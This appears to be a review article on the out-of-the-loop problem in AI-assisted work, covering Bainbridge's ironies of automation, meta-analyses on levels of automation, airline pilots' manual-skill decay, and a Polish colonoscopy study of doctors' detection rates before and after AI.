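# Remedies for automation failures in AI-assisted work: skill practice, training, explanations, active involvement and joint testing

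## How automation weakens the people who supervise it, and what has been proposed

The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who supervise automation become less able to notice when it fails and to take over. Researchers first described it among aircraft pilots and industrial plant operators, whose work had shifted from controlling a process to watching a computer control it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has since brought the same arrangement to hospitals, offices and private cars. For example, a doctor may check a program's reading of a scan, and a programmer may review code that a model wrote. Their role is largely to catch the machine's errors, but they get little practice at this when the machine is usually right.

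Five remedies recur in the literature. People can keep practising the task without the machine, or train on the errors it typically makes. The system can explain its output. Designers can divide the work so that the person stays active in the decision, and organisations can test people and AI together before relying on them. Most of this research comes from human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, and much of it goes back to one short paper.

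### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is about process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that a designer who thinks of the human operator as unreliable automates every task that a computer can handle. The operator is left with the two jobs for which automation prepares people worst: monitoring whether the automatic system is working and taking over when it is not.

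An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. The experienced operator is better at timing adjustments and judging how large to make them, but these skills fade without use. A former expert who has spent years watching a computer run the plant may therefore handle it like a beginner when taking over, unable to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault or from a clumsy adjustment. A takeover also calls for more skill than normal running, because it usually comes when something has already gone wrong.

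Diagnosing the fault also takes knowledge. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. They do not retain classroom teaching without practical exercises. An operator also needs to know what the plant is doing now and what it is about to do. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to work this out. An operator who takes over in response to an alarm does not have that time and must act quickly on minimal information.

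Monitoring is no easier. Laboratory vigilance studies found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can detect problems, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge wrote that a person who monitors a computer's decisions has "an impossible task". A company installs the computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria. The person therefore cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decisions, it is hard to see why it should be relied on to choose which ones to accept.

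Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if management rejected that idea. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Bainbridge also recommended that automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a fault can hide it until it is beyond control. Where a person has to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should reach them by methods and at a pace that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Because operators rarely need to intervene in the most successful systems, those systems might need the greatest investment in training.

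Bainbridge's 1983 paper contains no experiment, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The limit on vigilance rested on laboratory work, but the worry that later supervisors would never acquire the skills early supervisors had gained from years of manual control was still a forecast. Barry Strauch, who had worked at the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, followed Bainbridge's concerns through later accidents in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017) and judged that the problems remained. Accident reports can show that supervisors fail in the ways Bainbridge described, but they provide little evidence of how often supervisors step in successfully, because successful interventions seldom lead to a report.

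### Attention, understanding and skill

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) lists four problems with operators being "out of the loop": they miss changes in the system, trust the computer too much, lose track of what the system is doing, and lose manual skill. The first two are largely matters of attention, so a takeover can fail for three reasons: the person was not paying attention, did not understand the situation, or no longer had the skill to act.

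Two of Kaber and Endsley's examples come from aviation. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off at Detroit, killing all but one of the people on board. The crew had not set the flaps and slats correctly. They had the skill to do so and would have known what a wrong setting meant, but they did not check and relied on an automatic warning that failed to sound. In the second example, the autopilot of a Boeing 747 over the Pacific compensated for a failing engine, which masked the problem until the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft. The 747 fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. They had instruments in front of them but lacked a correct picture of what the autopilot was doing.

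Several terms describe the kind of lapse seen in Detroit. Complacency means checking an automated system too little because it usually works. Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong and that the person could have rejected. The last condition matters because people who have no way to spot an error can't catch it by being more careful.

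Situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. Wickens, in the lecture slides *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, connects these levels to how things go wrong when people take over from automation. People who stop watching the process lose the first level and do not notice the failure. Those who keep watching but no longer understand what the automation is doing lose the second, so they intervene wrongly, too late or not at all.

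*Humanwashing* (2026) points out that research on out-of-the-loop performance is mainly about a loop of information, which is different from a loop of control. An employee with the authority to veto every AI decision is in the control loop, but the veto is of little use if the employee has no idea what the system is doing.

Automation can weaken skill in two ways. Deskilling is the loss of a skill a person already had because the machine now does the task. AI help can also prevent skill formation, which is acquiring the skill in the first place. Bainbridge's retrained manual operators were in danger of deskilling, while their successors faced a failure of skill formation. The distinction matters in practice because refresher sessions are designed for people who have already learned the skill.

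A remedy for one cause of failure can be useless against another. An alarm may rouse an inattentive operator, but it cannot restore a lost skill. A pilot who practises manual flying every week may still act wrongly after misreading the autopilot's mode. Explanations, live displays and training on the machine's errors all address understanding, and the training may also make people more watchful. Keeping the person active in the decision mainly addresses attention, but it also addresses skill if the person does enough of the task for it to count as practice. Joint testing measures how well people and AI perform together, including when the AI is wrong. It can show whether the other measures have worked, but it does not itself improve attention, skill or understanding.

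### What the experiments found

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published the most cited experiment on this point in 1995. Participants worked on a navigation task with the help of an expert system, an older kind of AI program that applies rules written by people. At the low end of automation, the person kept control of the decision, and at higher levels the program took over more of it. Then the expert system failed, and participants had to carry on without it. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Intermediate levels of automation produced better results than high ones, and this finding started a long line of research on sharing tasks between people and machines.

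*Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) cites Endsley and Kiris for the point that a person who only monitors becomes a passive processor of information. Such a person may still perceive the basic facts but understand less of how the situation is changing. On this account, a supervisor can read every gauge correctly and still be unready to act, so rules that only require people to pay attention would not fully solve the problem.

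One experiment with one task cannot show how general the effect is, so Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Dietrich Manzey and Huiyang Li combined eighteen experiments in a meta-analysis published in 2014. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by "degree of automation", which rises when the machine takes on later stages of a task or does more within a stage. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a hospital, software might flag abnormal symptoms, propose a diagnosis, recommend a treatment or run the infusion pump.

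For each experiment, the team then used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ranking by automation matched the ranking by results. Tau runs from −1 (one ranking exactly reverses the other) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (complete agreement). For performance while the automation worked, the average was +0.51 across sixteen experiments. For performance after the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand, it was −0.34 across nine. Situation awareness also fell as automation increased, with an average of −0.29 across eleven. More automation therefore tended to improve performance while it worked and worsen performance after it failed. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, because a higher tree falls harder.

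The pattern looked much stronger in six experiments that compared automation which only analyses information with automation which also selects an action, with averages of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 deserves less weight than its size suggests, because only two of the six experiments appear to have measured manual performance after a breakdown. The team suggested that people keep the situation in mind better when they choose an action themselves than when they approve a machine's choice. This explanation is directly relevant to AI tools that recommend a treatment or write the finished text.

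The analysis used rankings and counted a difference only where the original experiment had found it statistically significant, so it gives much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Of the eleven experiments on situation awareness, five found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. Fourteen of the eighteen experiments used students as participants. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the result, but with only three experiments on experts they had little chance of detecting an effect of expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning object more fundamentally to using such experiments to predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable, so design principles should come from studying complex workplaces directly.

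The meta-analysis is also limited as evidence about AI because, in these nine experiments, the automation stopped and the person resumed the task. An AI adviser that misreads an X-ray presents its wrong answer in the same form as a right one, so the person must notice the error before taking over. The meta-analysis therefore supports a trade-off between the benefits of automation in routine operation and performance after a breakdown, but it gives less direct evidence about errors that look like ordinary output.

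### Why AI makes supervision harder

Forty years after Bainbridge, Endsley (2023) took up that question in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*. The paper starts from the automation conundrum, Endsley's earlier name for the principle that the more automation there is and the more reliable it is, the less likely its supervisors are to know what matters and be able to take over. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) adopts the same principle and adds a reason for it, which is that people often automate a task so that they can do something else at the same time. Their divided attention is then intended, so it makes little sense to blame them for it.

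Endsley listed five ironies of AI. One, that AI "is still not that intelligent", is out of date because it described the ChatGPT of early 2023, and models have become far more capable since. The other four grow worse as AI improves.

People who supervise a machine rely on a mental model, a working idea of how it behaves and where it fails. Conventional automation is hard to model even though people wrote its rules. A system that learns from data is harder to model because it has no such rules to read, and even its developers may not know which features of a situation it responds to. An update can also change how the system behaves, making what a user has learned about its weak spots outdated without the user noticing.

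The next irony is that more capable AI lowers people's situation awareness, and they cannot rely on noticing the loss in order to compensate for it. Someone who knows that a system struggles in certain conditions can watch it more closely then, and someone who feels lost can slow down and look for more information. Both responses depend on recognising that one's awareness is low. However, Endsley cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's measured situation awareness and their own estimate of it.

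The bias Endsley describes makes a person and an AI less accurate together than a common calculation predicts. Suppose an AI errs in five cases out of a hundred, and a person working alone would catch nine out of ten of those errors. If the two judged independently, only one wrong answer in two hundred cases would get through. But people who see the AI's recommendation first tend to anchor on it and then look for evidence that confirms it, so they miss more of its errors. Supervisors usually cannot correct for this by knowing the AI's biases, because those are hidden from users and often from developers too.

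The remaining irony is that a chatbot's fluency makes its answers harder to judge. People judge information partly by its source, its age, and any gaps or contradictions in it. A chatbot removes these cues when it merges many sources into one confident answer, so any errors that remain as accuracy improves still read like correct statements. Endsley expected such systems to become more factually accurate, but still regarded the missing cues as the central difficulty.

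These arguments come from earlier research on automation, and Endsley offered no new experiment to measure how much AI adds to the problem. The evidence was thinnest on skill. Endsley wrote in 2023 that relatively little research had examined how AI affects the development and upkeep of the skills people need. The operators Bainbridge described risked losing both manual control skills and the ability to diagnose problems. AI mainly takes over perceptual and cognitive work, so supervisors often risk losing the judgement they need to check it.

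### The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's recommendations

The fullest list of remedies is in *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), a professional association with over 3,000 members, including psychologists and engineers. Four of the document's eleven recommendations apply to AI in general and cover labelling, fakes, bias and the liability of developers. The other seven apply to safety-critical uses such as flying, driving and healthcare. Whole sentences of the document also appear in Endsley's 2023 article, so the two are not independent opinions.

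In Recommendation 5, the Society says an AI should explain why it made each recommendation or took each action, in a form suited to the user. It says that several studies have demonstrated the benefits of such explanations. Endsley is more guarded, reporting research in which people formed badly wrong ideas of how an AI system worked and kept them even when given explanations. Explanations also take time to read. A driver with seconds to react does not have that time, and a clinician with a long list of patients may not either.

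In Recommendation 6, the Society asks for transparency, meaning live information on what the AI is doing, how confident it is, whether it can handle the case at hand, and how reliable its sensors or data are. The evidence here looks stronger. Wickens reports that of fifteen studies of transparency, twelve found that it reduced the harm from automation failures and none found that it increased it. However, Wickens also counts explanations, access to the raw data and even advance instruction on how the automation can fail as transparency. The studies therefore support giving people more insight into the system, but not specifically through the live display that the Society describes. A display of confidence can also mislead people if the AI misjudges its own reliability.

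Under recommendation 7, developers would have to test safety-critical AI in realistic conditions with representative users. The tests would have to show that people can detect the AI's deficiencies and take control in the time available, even when their vigilance is low and other tasks compete for their attention. According to the accompanying text, the system should be at least as safe as manual operation, both where the AI is reliable and where it is not. Neither an accuracy score for the AI alone nor a trial in which alert volunteers know that an error is coming would be enough for this kind of joint testing.

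Recommendation 10 makes developers responsible for training users in the AI's capabilities, limits and behaviour, and for renewing that training with each software update. This would be a heavy burden for a product that changes every few weeks. The Society's explanatory text calls for follow-on training only when an update affects the AI's behaviour, but developers would still need to know which updates do. Recommendation 8 covers alerts when a person must step in, and Recommendation 9 covers a safe fallback state when the AI fails. Bainbridge had similarly proposed alarms and automatic shutdown.

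The recommendations address the three causes of failed takeover unevenly, though they cover understanding well. They propose alerts to support attention and include attention in the tests, but they do not recommend organising the work so that people stay involved. One way to do this is cognitive forcing, in which the interface makes people think before they see or accept the AI's answer.

HFES mentions "loss of skills" only once, in its opening, where it is listed with employment and inequality among the potential long-term effects of AI. None of the eleven recommendations includes practising without the AI. Endsley, whose article is otherwise close to the guardrails, does call for methods to help people keep the cognitive skills they need to perform both alone and with the machine.

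The test in recommendation 7 would detect that people have lost the skill to take over only if they had already lost it when they were tested. If a hospital tests a new AI tool with its present doctors, most of them will have learned the work without it, and they may take over competently. That result is weak evidence of how the same doctors would perform after five years of relying on the tool, or how colleagues who trained with it from the start would perform. Testing would have to continue for years to detect a decline, and the remedy would then still be practice.

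In March 2026 the Society responded to the US government's push to bring AI into military operations, which the Society considers premature. *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026) urges Congress to prohibit AI in critical applications, including defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transportation, unless it meets certain conditions. The system must give its overseers live information on its state, its goals, its projected actions and its ability to handle the situation. It must remain accountable to human decision makers and resist outside manipulation. Careful testing must also show that it performs accurately in its context of use, that unexpected behaviour can be caught and corrected, and that it helps the people working with it to understand its decisions and to detect and respond to its errors.

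The appeal has no legal force; duties of oversight come from legislation such as the European Union's. It goes further than the guardrails in that it would make transparency and testing conditions of using AI at all. Although HFES warns Congress that sustained reliance on AI can erode workers' skills and, with them, their ability to intervene, its conditions include neither practice without the AI nor the training that the guardrails required.

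## Airline pilots and the practice of manual flying

Airlines have the longest experience with practising without automation, the remedy missing from the HFES lists. Pilots follow both of Bainbridge's suggestions to some extent. They return to the simulator regularly for training and licence checks, and some switch off the autopilot on ordinary flights to maintain their skills. Those skills are unusually easy to measure, because a simulator records how far the aircraft strays from its intended path.

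### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris was cruising over the Atlantic. The captain had left the cockpit, and two copilots were at the controls. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its final report that ice crystals had probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. According to the findings quoted in AINonline's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the airspeed readings became temporarily inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls changed to "alternate law", a backup mode with fewer automatic protections. The copilots therefore had to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude while working out which instruments to believe.

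The pilots made what the BEA called "inappropriate control inputs", which destabilised the flight path. The aircraft stalled (its wings no longer produced enough lift), and the crew did not recognise the stall in time to recover. According to AeroSafety World (2012), the magazine of the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft went from 35,000 feet into the ocean within four and a half minutes, killing all 216 passengers and 12 crew.

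The copilots failed both to control the aircraft and to diagnose what was wrong with it. We cannot tell from the accident alone whether they had lost these skills, had never properly learned them, or had them but could not use them when surprised. We also cannot tell whether more hand-flying would have helped them diagnose the problem.

### Hand control and thinking in the simulator

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested hand control and thinking separately in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a NASA simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The copilot, who was working with the experimenters, carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice and pointed out no errors. The results therefore describe what one pilot could do alone, and a normal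 crew might have caught some of the mistakes.

The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. Only two of the sixteen said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director turned off. (The flight director is a display that shows which way to steer.) Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they went off course on just one of 48 assignments and missed seven of 48 speed targets, compared with four when the autopilot was flying. They kept speed worst with partial automation. When they broke off a landing with the autopilot off but the flight director and automatic throttle on, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets, compared with 2 of 32 when they flew manually, with the flight director off too.

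The pilots did much worse at navigation. The experimenters took away the computer that tracks the route and had them navigate by radio beacon, which all sixteen had learned in early training and none still practised. Almost all could tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but four then failed to begin a descent they had read aloud from the chart, three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot made no such error. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next, which is a failure of situation awareness.

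The experimenters also disabled the warnings for instrument faults without telling the pilots, then introduced three faults. The counts below are out of sixteen pilots.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Strayed off altitude or heading, or reached a stall warning | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
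| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The airspeed fault resembles the one on Air France 447, but here the readings were all wrong in the same way, so pilots could not find the error by comparing them. Fifteen pilots followed the false airspeed until the stall warning went off, though the same number eventually diagnosed the fault. Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one did so thirteen times. At the first warning, fourteen pilots lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

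The pilots usually noticed that something was wrong, but they had trouble checking, diagnosing and responding before the fault had consequences. Seven of them said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, and they did no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures, which fits Bainbridge's advice to teach general strategies. With so few pilots, though, the comparison could easily miss a real benefit.

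Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings after the airspeed fault (0.76). Casner and colleagues take this as a sign that pilots keep their thinking skills by actively following the automation. This is plausible, but some people may be less attentive both when supervising and when flying by hand. The researchers also had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they inferred the decline from what the pilots had once learned. They warn that the good result for hand control depends on thorough initial training and may not hold for future pilots who get less of it.

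### Recent practice

If skill depends on practice, pilots who have flown by hand recently should do better than those who have not. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested this with 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline. Each flew a simulator approach with one engine shut down, a crosswind and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle, then had to abandon the landing because cloud hid the runway. An examiner graded 22% of the pilots as tolerable but weak, although all of them had just passed their annual licence check.

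Total flying hours did not predict performance on any measure, but the number of manual approaches flown in the past month, which ranged from none to ten and averaged three, predicted some. Pilots with more recent practice held their speed more steadily on the approach. After allowing for total hours, the correlation between recent practice and variation in speed was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences between pilots on this measure. Ebbatson examined some seventy measures, so a few of the weaker correlations probably arose by chance, but this one is too strong to be a chance result. Poor speed control features in many accidents that investigators attribute to manual handling.

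Ebbatson's pilots flew short routes, often several a day. Long-haul pilots make far fewer landings, and Ebbatson expected them to do worse. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains, who had averaged 3.4 landings in the past month, with 30 short-haul first officers, who had averaged 16.6. The airline scheduled nearly all of them for the test, which avoided the usual bias toward confident volunteers. Seven of the captains went outside the limits allowed in a licence test, compared with two of the first officers.

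All of these pilots had four simulator sessions a year, which did not guarantee an acceptable manual approach. The captains' last two sessions had concentrated on operational decisions, while the first officers had practised manual flying. The captains were also twenty years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of landing less often.

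*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, partly separated the effect of recent practice from the effects of rank and age. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four equal groups: captains and first officers from both short-haul and long-haul fleets. Fleet predicted precision best, and recent practice mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. Rank and age therefore cannot explain the whole difference. Long-haul and short-haul pilots still differ in more than how often they practise, but together with Ebbatson's results, the study is good evidence that hand-flying precision depends on recent practice.

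Pilots can become less precise without losing the ability to fly, so this result is compatible with Casner's finding that hand control survives a lack of practice. Casner and colleagues counted errors large enough to matter in operation, while Ebbatson and Haslbeck also measured small deviations.

### How fast unused skills fade

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 53 articles on what happens to trained skills when people stop using them. The loss was close to zero immediately after training. After more than a year it reached 1.4 standard deviations, so the average person did worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training. People lost more skill on cognitive tasks (1.15 standard deviations, averaged over all intervals) than on physical ones (0.75), which is consistent with how Casner's pilots performed.

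Part of that gap may come from how the experiments measured performance. Losses were three times as large when researchers measured accuracy as when they measured speed, and they measured accuracy more often in the cognitive tasks. Also, 88% of the data came from laboratories, and the participants had not used the skill at all in the meantime. Someone who watches a machine do the job might lose the skill more slowly.

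A newer and much larger meta-analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports. It estimated that people lose half the accuracy they gained from training after about six and a half months without using a skill, and half the gain in speed after about thirteen months. These figures are for procedures with a physical component, so we cannot use them to estimate how quickly a radiologist would lose the ability to read a scan.

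People may retain workplace training better than laboratory training. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (2010) found an average loss of only 0.38 standard deviations and no clear linear relation between the loss and the time without use. Employers therefore cannot derive a refresher schedule from these averages, but the averages do suggest that a yearly session is too infrequent when accuracy matters and people otherwise never do the task themselves.

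### What regulators require and advise

In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, which encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. According to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*, the agency did so because flight data had revealed "an increase in manual handling errors" and because continuous use of automation could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly. The National Business Aviation Association (NBAA, 2013) summarised the advice as turning off the autopilot when workload is low, including during cruise outside the airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation.

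Quiet periods are a sensible time to practise because a mistake is then less serious, but hand-flying a steady cruise mostly exercises the skill that Casner's pilots had kept. It gives little practice in navigating without the computer or diagnosing a fault. Casner and colleagues also judged that steering by the flight director with the autopilot off was probably not enough to maintain pilots' skill at reading the basic instruments. Eleven of their sixteen pilots flew this way at least sometimes.

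A later FAA alert called for manual flying to be part of airlines' written policy, ground and flight training, and proficiency checks. The circular that followed, *Flightpath Management* (2022), covers manual flying together with managing the automation, monitoring, and controlling the aircraft's speed and height. It says that every pilot should be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, and that an airline's policy should identify suitable opportunities to do so on ordinary flights. It also warns that a policy that covers only the use of automation can shift responsibility from the pilots to the system.

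US rules require airlines to train pilots in these subjects, but the circular has no legal force, so practice on ordinary flights is only a recommendation. Europe's guidance is similar. In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency revised its 2013 bulletin for national authorities and aircraft operators, *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), which is also not mandatory.

Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, from the aviation training press, quotes complaints that many airlines discourage or even prohibit manual flying on ordinary flights. Pilots also fear that the airline's flight-data monitoring will single them out if they stray from the expected path. Pilots Ebbatson interviewed called this a "catch 22", because they risked a deviation if they turned the automation off but lost skill if they left it on. The pilots whose skills have decayed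 most have the most to fear from monitoring, so those who choose to practise may well be the ones who need it least.

### Whether practice improves takeovers

The simulator studies show a correlation between practice and precision. None of them varied how much pilots practised and then compared how well those pilots took over from failing automation, so they do not test the regulators' measures. Pilots who fly well may also choose to fly by hand more often, which would produce the same correlation even if practice had no effect. Haslbeck and Hoermann's comparison of fleets is less open to this objection, because how many landings a pilot makes depends largely on the routes, but it is still not an experiment.

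According to the FAA, the 2022 guidance is based on extensive study of accidents and incidents in which poor management of the flight path played a part. Such a study can justify looking for a remedy, but it doesn't show that this one works. A direct test would assign some crews extra manual practice, then give all crews an unexpected failure some months later and compare their responses. Counting accidents before and after a new policy would provide much weaker evidence, because accidents are rare and airlines change their aircraft, procedures and training over the same years.

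Such a test would have to use an unfamiliar failure. The pilots who flew the approaches in Ebbatson's and Haslbeck's studies knew that the automation was off and what they had to do next. In an actual takeover, pilots may first have to realise that the automation is failing and then work out why, which is where the pilots in Casner's study had the most trouble. The evidence that practice helps is therefore stronger for flying precisely after a takeover than for recognising that one is needed.

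### From the cockpit to the office and the clinic

Airline dispatchers face a similar problem. Immanuel Barshi, a NASA researcher and qualified airline pilot, writes in *In, On, and Out of the Loop* (2024) that they increasingly rely on neural networks to produce flight plans from the wind, the aircraft's weight, the traffic and many other variables, and that they mostly cannot see how the program arrived at a plan. For a dispatcher, the equivalent of manual flying would be working out some plans unaided.

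The case for practising without automation may be stronger in offices and clinics than in the cockpit, because AI there mainly takes over thinking, and pilots who relied on automation had more trouble with thinking than with hand control. Loss of skill has already been reported among endoscopists who worked with AI. The practice would have to include making the judgement itself. A doctor who reads a whole scan before seeing the AI's result practises the skill needed to check it, but looking over the AI's finished report is closer to following a flight director.

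Few hospitals or offices have anything like a flight simulator or a compulsory proficiency check. They could have staff practice without the AI on old cases whose outcomes are known, so that mistakes harm no one and each person can be scored. Practice on live cases is more realistic, but if the AI improves decisions, the people affected get worse ones when it is switched off. Pilots face the same trade-off, so the FAA recommends that they practice manual flying in quiet moments.

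Even a well-practised doctor may accept an AI's wrong diagnosis without looking closely, because nothing marks it as wrong. Barshi advises air traffic controllers to learn the logic of their systems and to maintain "proper paranoia", the expectation that even a very reliable machine may go wrong at any minute. However, Casner and colleagues doubted whether people can be taught to monitor better, because it is hard to keep paying attention to a system that seldom fails. Training on the machine's typical errors at least gives people something specific to look for.

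Employers who schedule practice will also need a demanding test of whether it is working. The weak pilots in Ebbatson's study held valid licences and had passed a check the same day. Their weakness showed only when they then flew a harder approach.

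## Colonoscopy in Poland before and after AI

The best-known report of doctors losing skill after working with AI comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. During a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so the rate is a standard measure of a doctor's performance. But it also depends on the patients, unlike a simulator test in which every pilot can fly the same approach.

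### The fall from 28.4% to 22.4%

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used a trial that was already under way. In late 2021 the four centres installed a program that analyses the camera picture live and marks suspected polyps on the screen. After that, the program switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors worked with AI on some days and without it on others.

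The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the program was installed with unaided ones from about three months after. They left out the first hundred procedures at each centre after installation, while the doctors were getting used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | At least one adenoma found |
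|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | none | 795 | 226 (28.4%) |
| After it arrived | off | 648 | 145 (22.4%) |
| After it arrived | on | 734 | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower after AI was introduced (odds ratio 0.69, 0.53 to 0.89). Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation. Romańczyk told Fortune (Rogelberg, 2025) that the result was a surprise and that overreliance on the AI was probably part of the cause.

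The fall may have been mostly in less dangerous growths. Doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas (those most likely to become cancer) per colonoscopy before the AI arrived and 0.063 after. They found six cancers before and eight after. Both are rare, though, so the study could easily have missed a real decline in their detection.

### Other explanations

The trial assigned AI by date, so the days with and without AI in the second period are fairly comparable. But the claim about lost skill relies on a comparison between the two periods, which was not randomised. Anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have lowered the detection rate.

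Budzyń and colleagues stress that men made up 45% of the second group, up from 38% of the first, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas. But the median age also fell from 62 to 59, and age matters more than sex. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. Adjusting for both factors barely changed the odds ratio, from 0.70 to 0.69. However, the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those aged 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

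Workload is a second possible explanation. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to Poland's suspension of its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Their figures count only diagnostic procedures, so part of the increase probably replaced screening work, and total workload may have grown much less than Osmani's comparison suggests. But the same explanation worsens the problem of patient mix, because people from a waiting list may differ from those the centres would otherwise have seen. The researchers acknowledge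 the suspension as a possible confounder. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

Margaret Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford, notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that Budzyń and colleagues do not make clear whether all the patients examined without AI in the second period had been randomised to that group. They do say that the automatic switching also applied to diagnostic patients, which left doctors little room to choose who got the AI.

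If the doctors had become careless only when the AI was off, detection with the AI on should have matched or beaten the original 28.4%, but it was only 25.3%. Fewer adenomas among the winter patients would explain the low rates both with and without AI, as would careless habits that carried over to AI days. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is also small enough to be chance. Following four similar centres without AI over the same months would have helped to separate these explanations.

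Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues similarly propose that doctors used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using this kind of AI. If this explanation is right, the Polish doctors had a lapse of attention, close to complacency, and could still have found the adenomas if they had searched as before. Patients would be no better off, but the remedy would be different, since refresher training does little for someone who still has the skill.

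In a December 2025 reply to their critics, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori called the study hypothesis-generating and said the field needed good clinical studies to determine whether the effect was real. The correspondence also included a letter from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025).

### Contrary results from Japan and Norway

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, matched for patient characteristics. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the centre installed AI kept improving in colonoscopies done without it, while those who had found them in fewer patients stayed about the same.

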